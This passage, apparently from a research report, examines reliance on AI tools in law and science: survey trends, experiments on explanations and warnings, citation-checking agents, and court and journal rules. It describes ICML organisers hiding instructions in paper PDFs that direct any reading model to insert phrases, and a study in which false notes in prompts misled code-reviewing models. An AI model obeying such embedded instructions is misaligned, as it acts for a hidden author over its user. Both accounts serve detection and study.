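Newcomers probably can't explain all of the rise in distrust among developers, from 31% to 46%. The share of developers who used AI or planned to use it rose from 76% to 84%, so if only this group answered the question about trust, newcomers made up roughly a tenth of the 2025 answers. Even if all of them distrusted AI and nobody else had changed their mind, distrust would have risen only to about 38%.

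Differences in who took the survey are harder to rule out. Trust among developers in 2025 ranged from 56% in India to 22% in Germany. Still, the mix of countries would have to change very substantially to matter. To lower overall trust by ten points, developers in Germany would have to replace developers in India in about 29% of the sample.

The way Stack Overflow recruits its respondents is a bigger problem. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that people choose to take part and hear about the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's own website, blog and email list. In 2025, 35% of respondents said they visited Stack Overflow after running into problems with AI answers. Developers who are happy with those answers have less reason to visit and see the survey, so the sample may have become more sceptical as AI tools spread.

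Reported trust can also fall because the phrase "AI tools" now covers more kinds of tools. By 2025, 31% of the developers surveyed used agents, which can change many files at once. Suppose 45% of developers trust short code suggestions and 15% trust agents. If everyone answers with suggestions in mind one year, and 31% answer with agents in mind the next, trust falls from 45% to 36% even though opinions of each tool haven't changed. These trust levels are invented, but the nine-point fall is close to the one Stack Overflow reported.

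The 2026 survey doesn't show whether developers' trust has recovered. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports 30,903 valid responses, down from over 49,000 a year earlier. Almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. Neither figure is comparable with the earlier 33%, which measured trust without either condition. Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use and changed how it identified professional developers, according to Our World in Data.

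Other data from 2026 suggest that many developers think highly of the output. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) describes a survey of 28,945 developers by the programming software company JetBrains. Among those with one or two years' experience, 60% rated AI solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. Developers can think highly of AI code and still not trust it unread, and 58% needed more time to review AI output.

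To test whether people's judgement of AI tools has changed, researchers could ask the same people to rate the same AI answers each year. New respondents or new models could not explain a change in those ratings.

### From bans to routine use

Drug research went from bans on AI tools to wide use in about two years. Buntz cites a ZoomRx survey from early 2024 in which 13 of the 20 largest drug companies had banned employees from using ChatGPT. That year, 83% of life sciences professionals in a survey called the technology "overrated".

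Drug companies and their US regulator then adopted AI tools in 2025. Pfizer built its own version of GPT, called Charlie, and Moderna's chief executive described AI tools as "extensions of our team". The US Food and Drug Administration launched Elsa, a tool based on Claude, and its commissioner, Martin Makary, wanted all of the agency's centres to fully integrate AI by 30 June 2025. In early 2026, however, only 27% of the laboratory scientists Sapio surveyed said that public tools met their needs very well.

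The companies had banned ChatGPT mainly because they feared that employees would leak confidential data, so that sequence may not show a swing from doubt to enthusiasm and back. A company can ban a tool it considers accurate, or lift the ban once it has a secure version without trusting the answers more. Professionals were also calling the technology overrated before most of the adoption, so the doubts of 2026 may not be new. Sapio sells laboratory software with AI features, so it gains if scientists find public tools inadequate.

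Before AI tools were widely adopted in law, firms more often left them unused than banned them. The first widely reported sanction, in *Mata*, came in June 2023. Buntz reports that 78% of American law firms used no AI tools at the end of 2024. That roughly matches an American Bar Association survey, cited by LawNext, in which about 21% of firms used AI products made for lawyers. Cisco found that more than one in four organisations worldwide had banned generative AI, but that figure covers all industries.

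AI use among legal organisations roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026. By June 2026, some of the doubts were about how much value the tools provided. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) describes a survey of 1,816 professionals in law, tax and related fields. Most used AI, but far fewer got much value from it. According to Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Legal* (2026), AI met or exceeded expectations for 64% of professionals whose organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 29% of those whose organisation had none. A strategy may help, but organisations that already do well with AI are probably more likely to write one.

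Restrictions on AI use and encouragement to use it now exist side by side. In the Thomson Reuters Institute's survey, 40% of professionals said that some clients had told them to use AI and others had told them not to. Giving a single date for the profession's move from bans to adoption would hide that disagreement. Courts also sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases throughout the growth in use, so lawyers didn't have a period of confidence in which no failures were known.

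### What it costs to leave a sound tool unused

Rejecting a sound tool wastes the time it would have saved. In the GPT-4 trial, law students finished tasks 12% to 32% faster. At that rate, a lawyer who spends ten hours a week on such tasks would lose about one to three of them by not using the tool, before allowing for any extra checking. Rejecting a tool can also waste a colleague's work, as it did for the computational scientist whose models nobody would use.

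Law firms may lose clients too. Thomson Reuters reports that 32% of in-house lawyers were reconsidering their relationships with firms that didn't show clear value from AI, or would do so within a year. The company sells AI tools to law firms, and clients who say they will reconsider often stay, so the figure is weak evidence of how much business is at risk.

Doubt can also last longer than its cause. If a lawyer trusts a tool too much, she keeps using it and some of its errors will eventually come to light, but if she has stopped using it, she no longer sees how well it performs. If the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2% a year after she gives it up, she has to learn this from published tests, which may concern an older model, or from the vendor, whose claims she has reason to discount.

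A ban may not stop employees from using AI. Buntz cites data from Netskope, a security company, showing that 47% of people who used generative AI platforms did so through personal accounts that their employers didn't oversee. In a WalkMe survey, 78% of American workers who used AI on the job admitted to using unapproved tools. IBM found in 2025 that one in five organisations had suffered a data breach linked to such use, which added an average of $670,000 to the cost of a breach. These companies sell security or management software, and the surveys don't show how much of the unapproved use was a response to a ban. When employees did turn to unapproved tools because of a ban, their employer could not choose the tool or check how they used it, and still faced the risk of leaks that the ban was meant to prevent.

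## Which changes to tools and working habits improve reliance?

A ban on AI tools prevents overreliance, but users also lose the tools' correct answers. A better intervention would lead users to reject more wrong output and still accept correct output, so tests have to measure both rates. The main experiments that did so tested members of the public or doctors, not practising lawyers or scientists.

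### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. The questions were hard, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each one correctly. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictitious AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

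| Answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 79 seconds |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources helped people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but added about 21 seconds per question. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers. All the rejection rates are low because the questions had tempting wrong answers, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

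Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When people opened at least one, they rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they opened none. Careful people may open sources more often, which would account for part of that difference.

The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. Legal and scientific citations can be harder to use, because a real source may seem to support a claim that is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how 46 dermatology doctors handled such citations. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a retrieval-augmented tool's answer and citations. The doctors judged whether each citation supported the tool's answer, and could then change their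 own answer.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they disagreed with the tool, their decisions were closely linked to what they thought of its citations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, doctor wrong: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
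| Tool wrong, doctor right: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Supportive citations were a useful signal. The tool was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. But doctors who had the right answer usually gave it up when they thought the citations supported a wrong one. The citations may not have caused this, because a doctor already persuaded by the tool's answer might have read its sources more generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

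### When an explanation makes checking easier

The explanations in Kim's experiment mostly gave readers more reasons to believe an answer without giving them an easy way to test it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's output is easier than solving the problem alone.

This fits the earlier rule that checking is worthwhile only when *p* × *E*, the chance of an error times the loss from missing it, exceeds *v*, the time the check takes. If a statement has a 5% chance of being wrong and missing the error would waste 100 minutes, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than five minutes. A fluent paragraph about why a court ruled as it did doesn't reduce *v*, because the lawyer still has to spend perhaps seven minutes reading the case. An exact quotation with a page number might cut the check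 to two minutes, which makes it worthwhile. A passage taken out of context could still mislead her.

Increasing *E* should help too. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which making verification more worthwhile reduced overreliance. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected more wrong advice when they had a bonus and feedback.

An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim's experiment did so. One answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Since the contradictions appeared in only three questions, something else about those questions could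 explain part of the difference.

### Warnings, highlighting and hidden answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with GPT-4o's advice. They randomly divided 400 American adults into four groups. Everyone answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice that was randomly good or bad and could answer again. Participants earned a small bonus for correct answers.

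One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. A third saw the advice with low-confidence words highlighted in colour. The fourth saw reasoning that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

The next table gives the results for the LSAT questions. Unlike Kim's figures, these cover only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

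| Type of advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% |

Only the disclaimer improved both rates, and it added little reading time, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and her co-authors combined the two rates into one ratio and compared each intervention with plain advice on four versions of that ratio, one for the LSAT and three for the jars. Of these twelve comparisons, only the disclaimer's on the LSAT was statistically significant (p = 0.04). One such result in twelve would be unsurprising even if none of the interventions worked.

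The bean-jar experiment is a clearer example of an intervention that mostly replaces overreliance with underreliance. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved their estimate towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted bad advice rose from 15% to 43%. Some people probably ignored the advice because working out the number was too much trouble. People who saw advice without the number also spent nearly twice as long on it, relative to their first attempt, as those who saw advice with the number.

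Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is good. Suppose 100 people disagree with the advice, and it is good in 50 cases. Leaving out the number would stop 14 people from following bad advice and 12 from following good advice. If the advice were good in 80 cases, leaving out the number would stop about six from following bad advice and 19 from following good advice. Experiments with equal amounts of right and wrong advice therefore make general caution look more useful than it would be with an accurate tool.

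A disclaimer under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong. It can help only if it prompts users to check and their checks separate right answers from wrong ones. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore a constant warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*, another reason to expect little from a standard notice. More specific warnings may do better, although in the Boston University experiment they worked for misrepresented sources but not for mathematics.

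Highlighting uncertain words gives users information about a particular answer, but not quite the information they need. Bo's experiment coloured words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A model may split its probability between "held" and "found" in a sentence that is true either way, yet assign a high probability to a false date. Participants who saw the highlighting spent longer on the advice and rated it as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it without highlighting.

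Stated uncertainty has the same limitation. *Is That Clear?* cites an experiment in which people relied less on a model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Such phrases improve reliance only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. If it used them at random, users would reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

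### Deciding first, and other working habits

Everyone in Bo's experiment answered before seeing the advice, as did the dermatologists. This step may itself protect users, because someone who has already chosen an answer will notice when the tool disagrees. Liu and Gao describe a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos as evidence that asking people to decide first reduces overreliance. Users tend to give lower ratings to interventions that make them deliberate, according to *Is That Clear?*, so a vendor may hesitate to build one into a product.

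Overreliance can fall even if people also start rejecting right advice, and neither Bo's experiment nor the study of dermatologists included a group that saw the advice first. Deciding first also takes time. A lawyer can't write a whole brief to compare with the AI's version, but she could spend ten minutes noting the rule and the cases she expects to see. If the draft omits a case on her list, she would know to look into it, though the list can't help with cases she has never heard of.

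In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted misinformation in a model's answers as participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who adopted less of the misinformation tended to read the task carefully first, copy only the parts they needed and work more independently once they had verified the response. Those who adopted more of it often pasted whole passages, and ended up trusting the answer even when they hesitated and asked follow-up questions. The first group's habits may just be signs of a careful person, so teaching them might achieve less than the comparison suggests.

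Follow-up questions also did little in a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues. Sixteen people answered three questions each with ChatGPT, then answered them again after seeing examples of useful prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

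Those prompt examples were a very brief form of training, and there is little evidence on longer training. The law students in the GPT-4 trial had several hours of training, and those in the 2026 trial had instructions for questioning Gemini's answers. Neither trial included untrained students using the same tool for comparison, so the results can't show how much the training contributed.

### Software that checks citations

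Checking citations by hand is slow, so a program that did it well would make careful reliance much less time-consuming. To test how well current models do this, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 excerpts and tested each system on 390 of them. They took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 were statements by language models about what a case had decided, 258 of them false.

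The main system is an agent that can use different models. It lists the citations, quotations and legal claims in an excerpt, then selects what to look up. It can search CourtListener (the free archive of court opinions), read an opinion or search the web. After each step, it updates a record of which items are correct, hallucinated or unresolved. It can take up to 30 steps per excerpt, and averaged 15.3 with GPT-5.

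The paper's abstract reports 84.4% recall and an F1 score of 55.0% for GPT-5. Recall (*R*) is the share of real errors that the system flagged, and precision (*P*) is the share of its flags that were real errors. F1 combines the two into one score, which is low if either is low:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Rearranging this gives the precision, which the abstract leaves out:

*P* = (F1 × *R*) / (2*R* − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

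About 59% of GPT-5's flags were therefore false alarms. The paper's conclusion gives a best F1 score of 68.8%, which seems to contradict the abstract because it belongs to a different system, Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) running the model Opus 4.8. Claude Code missed more errors than GPT-5 but raised far fewer false alarms.

| | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
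| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Errors missed, per 100 | 16 | 37 |
| False alarms, per 100 errors | 122 | 20 |

The system with the higher F1 score may not be the better one for a lawyer. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 misses about 22 fewer than Claude Code but raises about 103 more false alarms. GPT-5 is the better choice if a missed error does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes five minutes to dismiss, the break-even point is a missed error that does as much harm as 24 minutes of lost work. Most errors in a court filing probably do more harm than that.

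This comparison assumes that the lawyer keeps checking every flag. Liu and Gao note that false alarms often cause people to stop using automated aids, and a lawyer who finds that most flags are wrong may start dismissing them unread. The benchmark tested the software on its own, so it doesn't measure how many errors lawyers would catch when using the software.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of flags in ordinary briefs. About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are faulty. If only one in twenty were, and each system kept the same recall and false-positive rate, Claude Code's precision would fall to about 34% and GPT-5's to about 10%. The same problem appears in science, where only a tenth of the papers flagged by Sakai and colleagues' software contained an invented reference.

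The tools for scientific references have similar strengths and weaknesses. Badalova and Mayr's counts for the most sensitive tool they tested give a recall of 97%, a precision of 47% and an F1 score of 63%. These figures are rough because the test was small. They also can't show whether legal or scientific citations are easier to check.

### What the citation checkers miss

GPT-5's agent found every non-existent case and every mismatched name in the test. It also caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresentations, which are false descriptions of what a case decided. It did worst on wrong page numbers, catching 52.8%, although according to the paper's conclusion, misrepresentation was the hardest type of error to detect across all systems. Misrepresentations probably do more harm than wrong page numbers, and GPT-5's agent missed one in six of them, while Claude Code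 missed about a third.

Some of these failures are due to restricted access to case law. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. Free copies often lack the official page numbers. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, so the agents could not have checked a page reference against them.

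Gaps in the free archive also cause false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it looked for other evidence, such as a later opinion citing the same case. A checker connected to a commercial database should avoid many of these mistakes, but self-represented litigants are the least likely to have one. In Canada, where the free service CanLII covers all courts, one tribunal said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

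GPT-5's agent ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test excerpts, even though the median excerpt had only two citations. A full brief may have dozens, so checking it would take many more steps and give the agent more chances to lose track. The planted errors may also differ from the ones that models make in real filings. But the agent also found more than ten genuine mistakes in the original briefs, such as misspelled case names, which suggests it could be useful on documents written without AI.

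The software is still not a complete check. The benchmark doesn't test for omissions, and CourtListener doesn't record whether a later court has overruled a case.

### When a second model is an independent check

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* ran his brief through three rounds of AI review and still filed 14 invented cases. A second model helps only if it catches the errors the first one actually makes, which may be the very errors it is prone to itself. Suppose a first model makes ten errors, and a second model usually misses 10% of false statements. If it misses the first model's errors at that rate, one remains. If both models learned the same misconceptions from similar training text, the second might miss 60% of these particular errors, leaving six. A third model trained on the same kind of text might not remove many more. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

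A check is more independent when it uses evidence that the writer of the draft did not have. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors in the citation benchmark when it had no database or search tools, compared with 84.4% as part of the agent. The model was the same in both cases, so using a different company's model may matter less than giving the checker access to the cited opinions. But if both models read the same misleading passage, or rely on a database that lacks the case that would correct them, the second is likely to repeat the first's error.

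The second model may also accept the first one's claims. Liu and Gao tested a similar problem with eleven model configurations that looked for security flaws in computer code. Along with the code, the models received notes from an analysis program, some of them deliberately false. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

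Instructions in the prompt did not reliably make the models more sceptical, and the best instruction failed on new examples. Asking the model in a separate request to verify each note against the code worked better. Showing one model which notes had failed that check raised its accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

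The experiment tested code, but the same weakness could affect a model reviewing a draft labelled "all citations verified". A lawyer or scientist could guard against it by starting a new conversation, leaving out the first model's assurances and asking about one claim at a time. She should give the model the full opinion or paper and ask for the passage that supports the claim. She can then read that passage herself, which is much faster than reading the whole source and doesn't depend on the second model's verdict.

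## What do courts, bar associations, journals and conferences require, and does it work?

Courts and journals regulate AI-assisted work mainly by requiring people to verify a document, disclose that they used AI, or certify that they checked the result, or by prohibiting AI for some tasks. Disclosure rules and prohibitions are hard to enforce because it is difficult to prove who used AI. But a judge does not need to know how a brief was written to enforce a rule that every cited case must exist.

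### Ethics opinions for lawyers

In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies its model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and check its output. How much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. They can check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. They can also draw on other people's expertise.

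The ABA's opinions are advisory because each state sets its own conduct rules. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina, and argues that it has substantially weakened the defence that a lawyer did not know AI could invent cases. The New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with their own, which may turn up a precedent the tool missed.

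Ethics opinions cover only lawyers, but most of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Court rules can apply to everyone who files a document.

### Court rules on filings

New York's rule, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. It allows lawyers and parties to use AI in preparing court papers and states that they should not have to disclose it. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) explains that the existing duties of people who submit papers apply whether or not they used AI.

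The new duty to review AI-assisted papers is in a model rule that each court can choose to adopt, not in Part 161 itself. Under the model rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must carefully review it and make sure it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did the review and that the paper contains no fabricated material. In courts without the model rule, New York's older rules against false factual statements and frivolous arguments still apply.

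Before Part 161, individual judges set their own requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes orders that required disclosure, independent review or both. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* discusses a proposed rule, apparently New York's, that deliberately left out a disclosure requirement but would not have prevented a judge with good reason, such as a suspicious citation, from asking about AI.

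On 28 May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida adopted a rule under which anyone who signs a court filing, with or without a lawyer, represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited" (*In re*, 2026, No. SC2026-0673). The rule took effect on 15 June and doesn't mention AI. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. A companion order stops local courts from requiring disclosure or certification of AI use, because several had created a "patchwork" of different obligations. Local courts can still warn people about AI and control how their own employees use it.

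The New York model rule applies only to people who used an AI tool, and some of them may not realise they did. The English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case, for example, reportedly got it from an AI answer in an ordinary internet search. Florida's rule applies regardless of where the citation came from.

Neither rule clearly covers all the errors that AI tools make. New York's words "fabricated or fictitious" fit an invented case better than a real case cited for something it doesn't support. Florida's rule doesn't define "accurately cited", which could mean that the volume and page are right or that the case supports the argument. Neither rule makes the signer certify that the brief includes every important precedent. Lawyers have a separate duty to tell the court about controlling authority against their client, but under the ABA's model rules that duty covers only authority they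 know about.

Federal trial courts also differ. The Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI, according to Restrepo and colleagues. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, plans no AI-specific orders and relies on sanctions. A nationwide certification requirement looks unlikely. Rule 11 of the federal civil rules already requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file. Committee papers for a meeting on 21 October 2026 recommended against adding an AI certification to the rule, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

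England and Wales also rely mainly on existing duties. In June 2025 the High Court held in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The court added that guidance alone was not enough to stop misuse. Separate guidance for judges does not recommend AI for legal research. Under that guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly need not always mention it, though a judge may ask.

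| Court | Must filers disclose AI use? | Rule on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New York state courts | State policy is against requiring it | Existing duties, plus the model rule where a court adopts it |
| Florida state courts | No, and local courts can't require it | Authorities exist and are accurately cited |
| Northern District of Texas | Yes, on the first page | Rule 11 |
| Federal court in Alexandria, Virginia | No general order requires it | Rule 11 |
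| England and Wales | Not routinely | Lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources |

Disclosure could help a judge decide which briefs to check, but only if lawyers who disclose AI use are more likely to have made errors. They may be less likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose lawyers write 1,000 briefs with AI, 900 of them carefully and 100 carelessly. Careful lawyers disclose AI use 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. If 1% of the careful briefs and 30% of the careless ones contain an invented case, about 2% of the disclosed briefs are faulty, compared with about 10% of the undisclosed ones. A judge who concentrated on the disclosed briefs would then be checking the group less likely to contain invented cases.

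It is too early to tell whether the rules in New York and Florida have reduced errors. Charlotin's database grew by about five entries a day both before and after the rules took effect. That is weak evidence about either state, because the database covers the whole world and judges often write about a faulty filing months after receiving it.

### Rules for judges and court staff

New York has stricter AI rules for its courts than for the people who file papers in them. In October 2025, the New York State Unified Court System announced a policy for AI use across the court system (*Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). The policy treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may produce incorrect or fabricated citations. It also requires AI training for all judges and employees.

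The court system's technology division must also approve tools before staff use them. Williams points out that approval means a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. A clerk could easily confuse the two. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) added ethical recommendations that judges may delegate drafting to AI but not judgement, and should independently validate its output. These recommendations would have applied to the kind of drafting that led to faulty orders in New Jersey and Mississippi, though judges in both places already had a review process, which they said their chambers had skipped.

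The court system also keeps auditable records of the prompts that judges and staff write. Investigators can use these records to find out how an error happened without relying on the memory of the person who made it, though the records do not prevent errors.

### Machine-generated evidence

A party may also offer AI output as evidence, such as a program's report that a doctor missed a diagnosis, and rules on filings don't cover this. When a human expert gives such an opinion, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the party to show that it is based on sufficient data and reliable methods. A party might avoid this requirement by presenting the program's report without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to the report.

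The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence is not in force. A federal advisory committee published it for comment in August 2025, but decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and requires notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. Judges would also consider whether anyone had tested the system in similar circumstances and whether the testers were independent of its developer.

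National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that a trial lawyers' association feared the original version of the proposal would make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others thought the proposal was too narrow, because it applies only when the party offering the evidence admits that AI produced it. Some also objected that paying for technical experts would favour richer litigants.

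The new wording may not settle which software the draft covers. At a meeting on 15 October 2026, experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts. The revised draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, that could include a satnav that estimates arrival times.

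Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the proposed rule on machine-generated evidence was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until officials adopt a rule, judges have to handle such evidence under the existing ones.

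Rule 707 would bar a party from using a system's output unless the party could show that the system was reliable. The rules on filings, by contrast, let a lawyer file a brief even if she can't show that her drafting tool is reliable, as long as she takes responsibility for the brief.

### What journals and conferences require

Major scientific publishers broadly agree that an AI model can't be an author and that human authors are responsible for the whole paper. They generally require authors to disclose substantial AI use. In 2025 Springer Nature exempted AI-assisted copy-editing from disclosure, and Elsevier exempted basic checks of grammar and spelling. Authors have to judge whether a heavily rewritten paragraph still counts as editing. Policies have changed quickly. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then allowed it with disclosure that November.

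Rules for peer reviewers are often stricter, partly because pasting an unpublished manuscript into a chat assistant can breach confidentiality. Al Bayan (2026) notes that several journals restrict or ban AI in peer review, yet more than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts. That figure doesn't show how many broke a rule, since some may have been assessing their own drafts or reviewing for journals that allow AI.

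Since 2023 arXiv has required authors to report significant use of text-generating tools. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs that section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains clear evidence that they did not check a model's output, such as invented references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference has to accept their papers before arXiv will.

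ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models, and organisers could reject papers for violations. When GPTZero reported invented references in papers at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, the organisers pointed out that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. arXiv, however, penalises authors for not checking a language model's output, whether or not their results are sound.

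In March 2026 another large conference, ICML, rejected 497 papers because their authors had used language models to review other submissions after agreeing not to. To detect this, the organisers had hidden instructions in the PDFs of submitted papers telling any model that read them to include certain phrases in its review. A human reviewer would not normally see the instructions and would be very unlikely to use those phrases by chance.

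This method gives much stronger proof than judging by writing style, but it misses many people. A reviewer who copied only a few paragraphs into a chat assistant, or spotted the unusual phrases and deleted them, could go undetected. The 497 papers are therefore evidence that reviewers broke the rule, but they can't be used to estimate how many did.

### How many authors disclose AI use

Very few papers disclose that their authors used AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu studied more than 5,000 journals and found that about 70% had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. They also examined the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI use, about one in 1,000. Even if only one in ten had involved AI, about 1% of those would have disclosed it.

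Some authors who didn't disclose AI use in their papers broke no rule. Some journals had no policy, many policies exempt light editing, and an author may have told the editor instead. But these exceptions would have to cover nearly all AI use to explain such a large gap between use and disclosure. According to Al Bayan, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, who studies research ethics at the University of Copenhagen, told *Nature* that most journals allow AI but require disclosure, and that many researchers don't comply.

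He and Bu also found that signs of AI writing grew about as quickly in journals with a policy as in those without one. Most of the policies were meant to make AI use visible rather than reduce it, so the low disclosure rate is better evidence than this growth that they haven't achieved their aim.

No comparable figures exist for court filings. The rise in AI-flagged text in federal complaints shows that AI use grew, but not how many lawyers complied with disclosure rules.

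### Disclosure can cost the author trust

Authors may hide AI use because readers think less of those who admit it. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments on trust in people who use AI for work such as teaching or writing. Participants trusted people who disclosed their AI use less than those who said nothing. They trusted people even less when someone else exposed the AI use.

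An author who cares only about her reputation will therefore weigh the trust she would lose by disclosing her AI use against the risk of being exposed if she doesn't. If she would lose *d* by disclosing and *x* by being exposed, and the chance of exposure is *q*, she loses less on average by staying silent when *q* × *x* is less than *d*. For example, if exposure is twice as damaging as disclosure, she does better by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below 50%. Real authors also care about honesty and formal penalties, both of which make disclosure more attractive.

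Readers may be right to trust AI-assisted papers less if those papers contain more errors. But they can learn almost nothing about whether the authors checked the references from a statement such as "we used ChatGPT to improve the writing". If readers discount every paper with such a statement, they would penalise careful authors for disclosing their AI use and still trust careless authors who don't disclose it. A statement of what the authors checked would be more useful, though readers would still have to believe it.

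### When software makes the accusation

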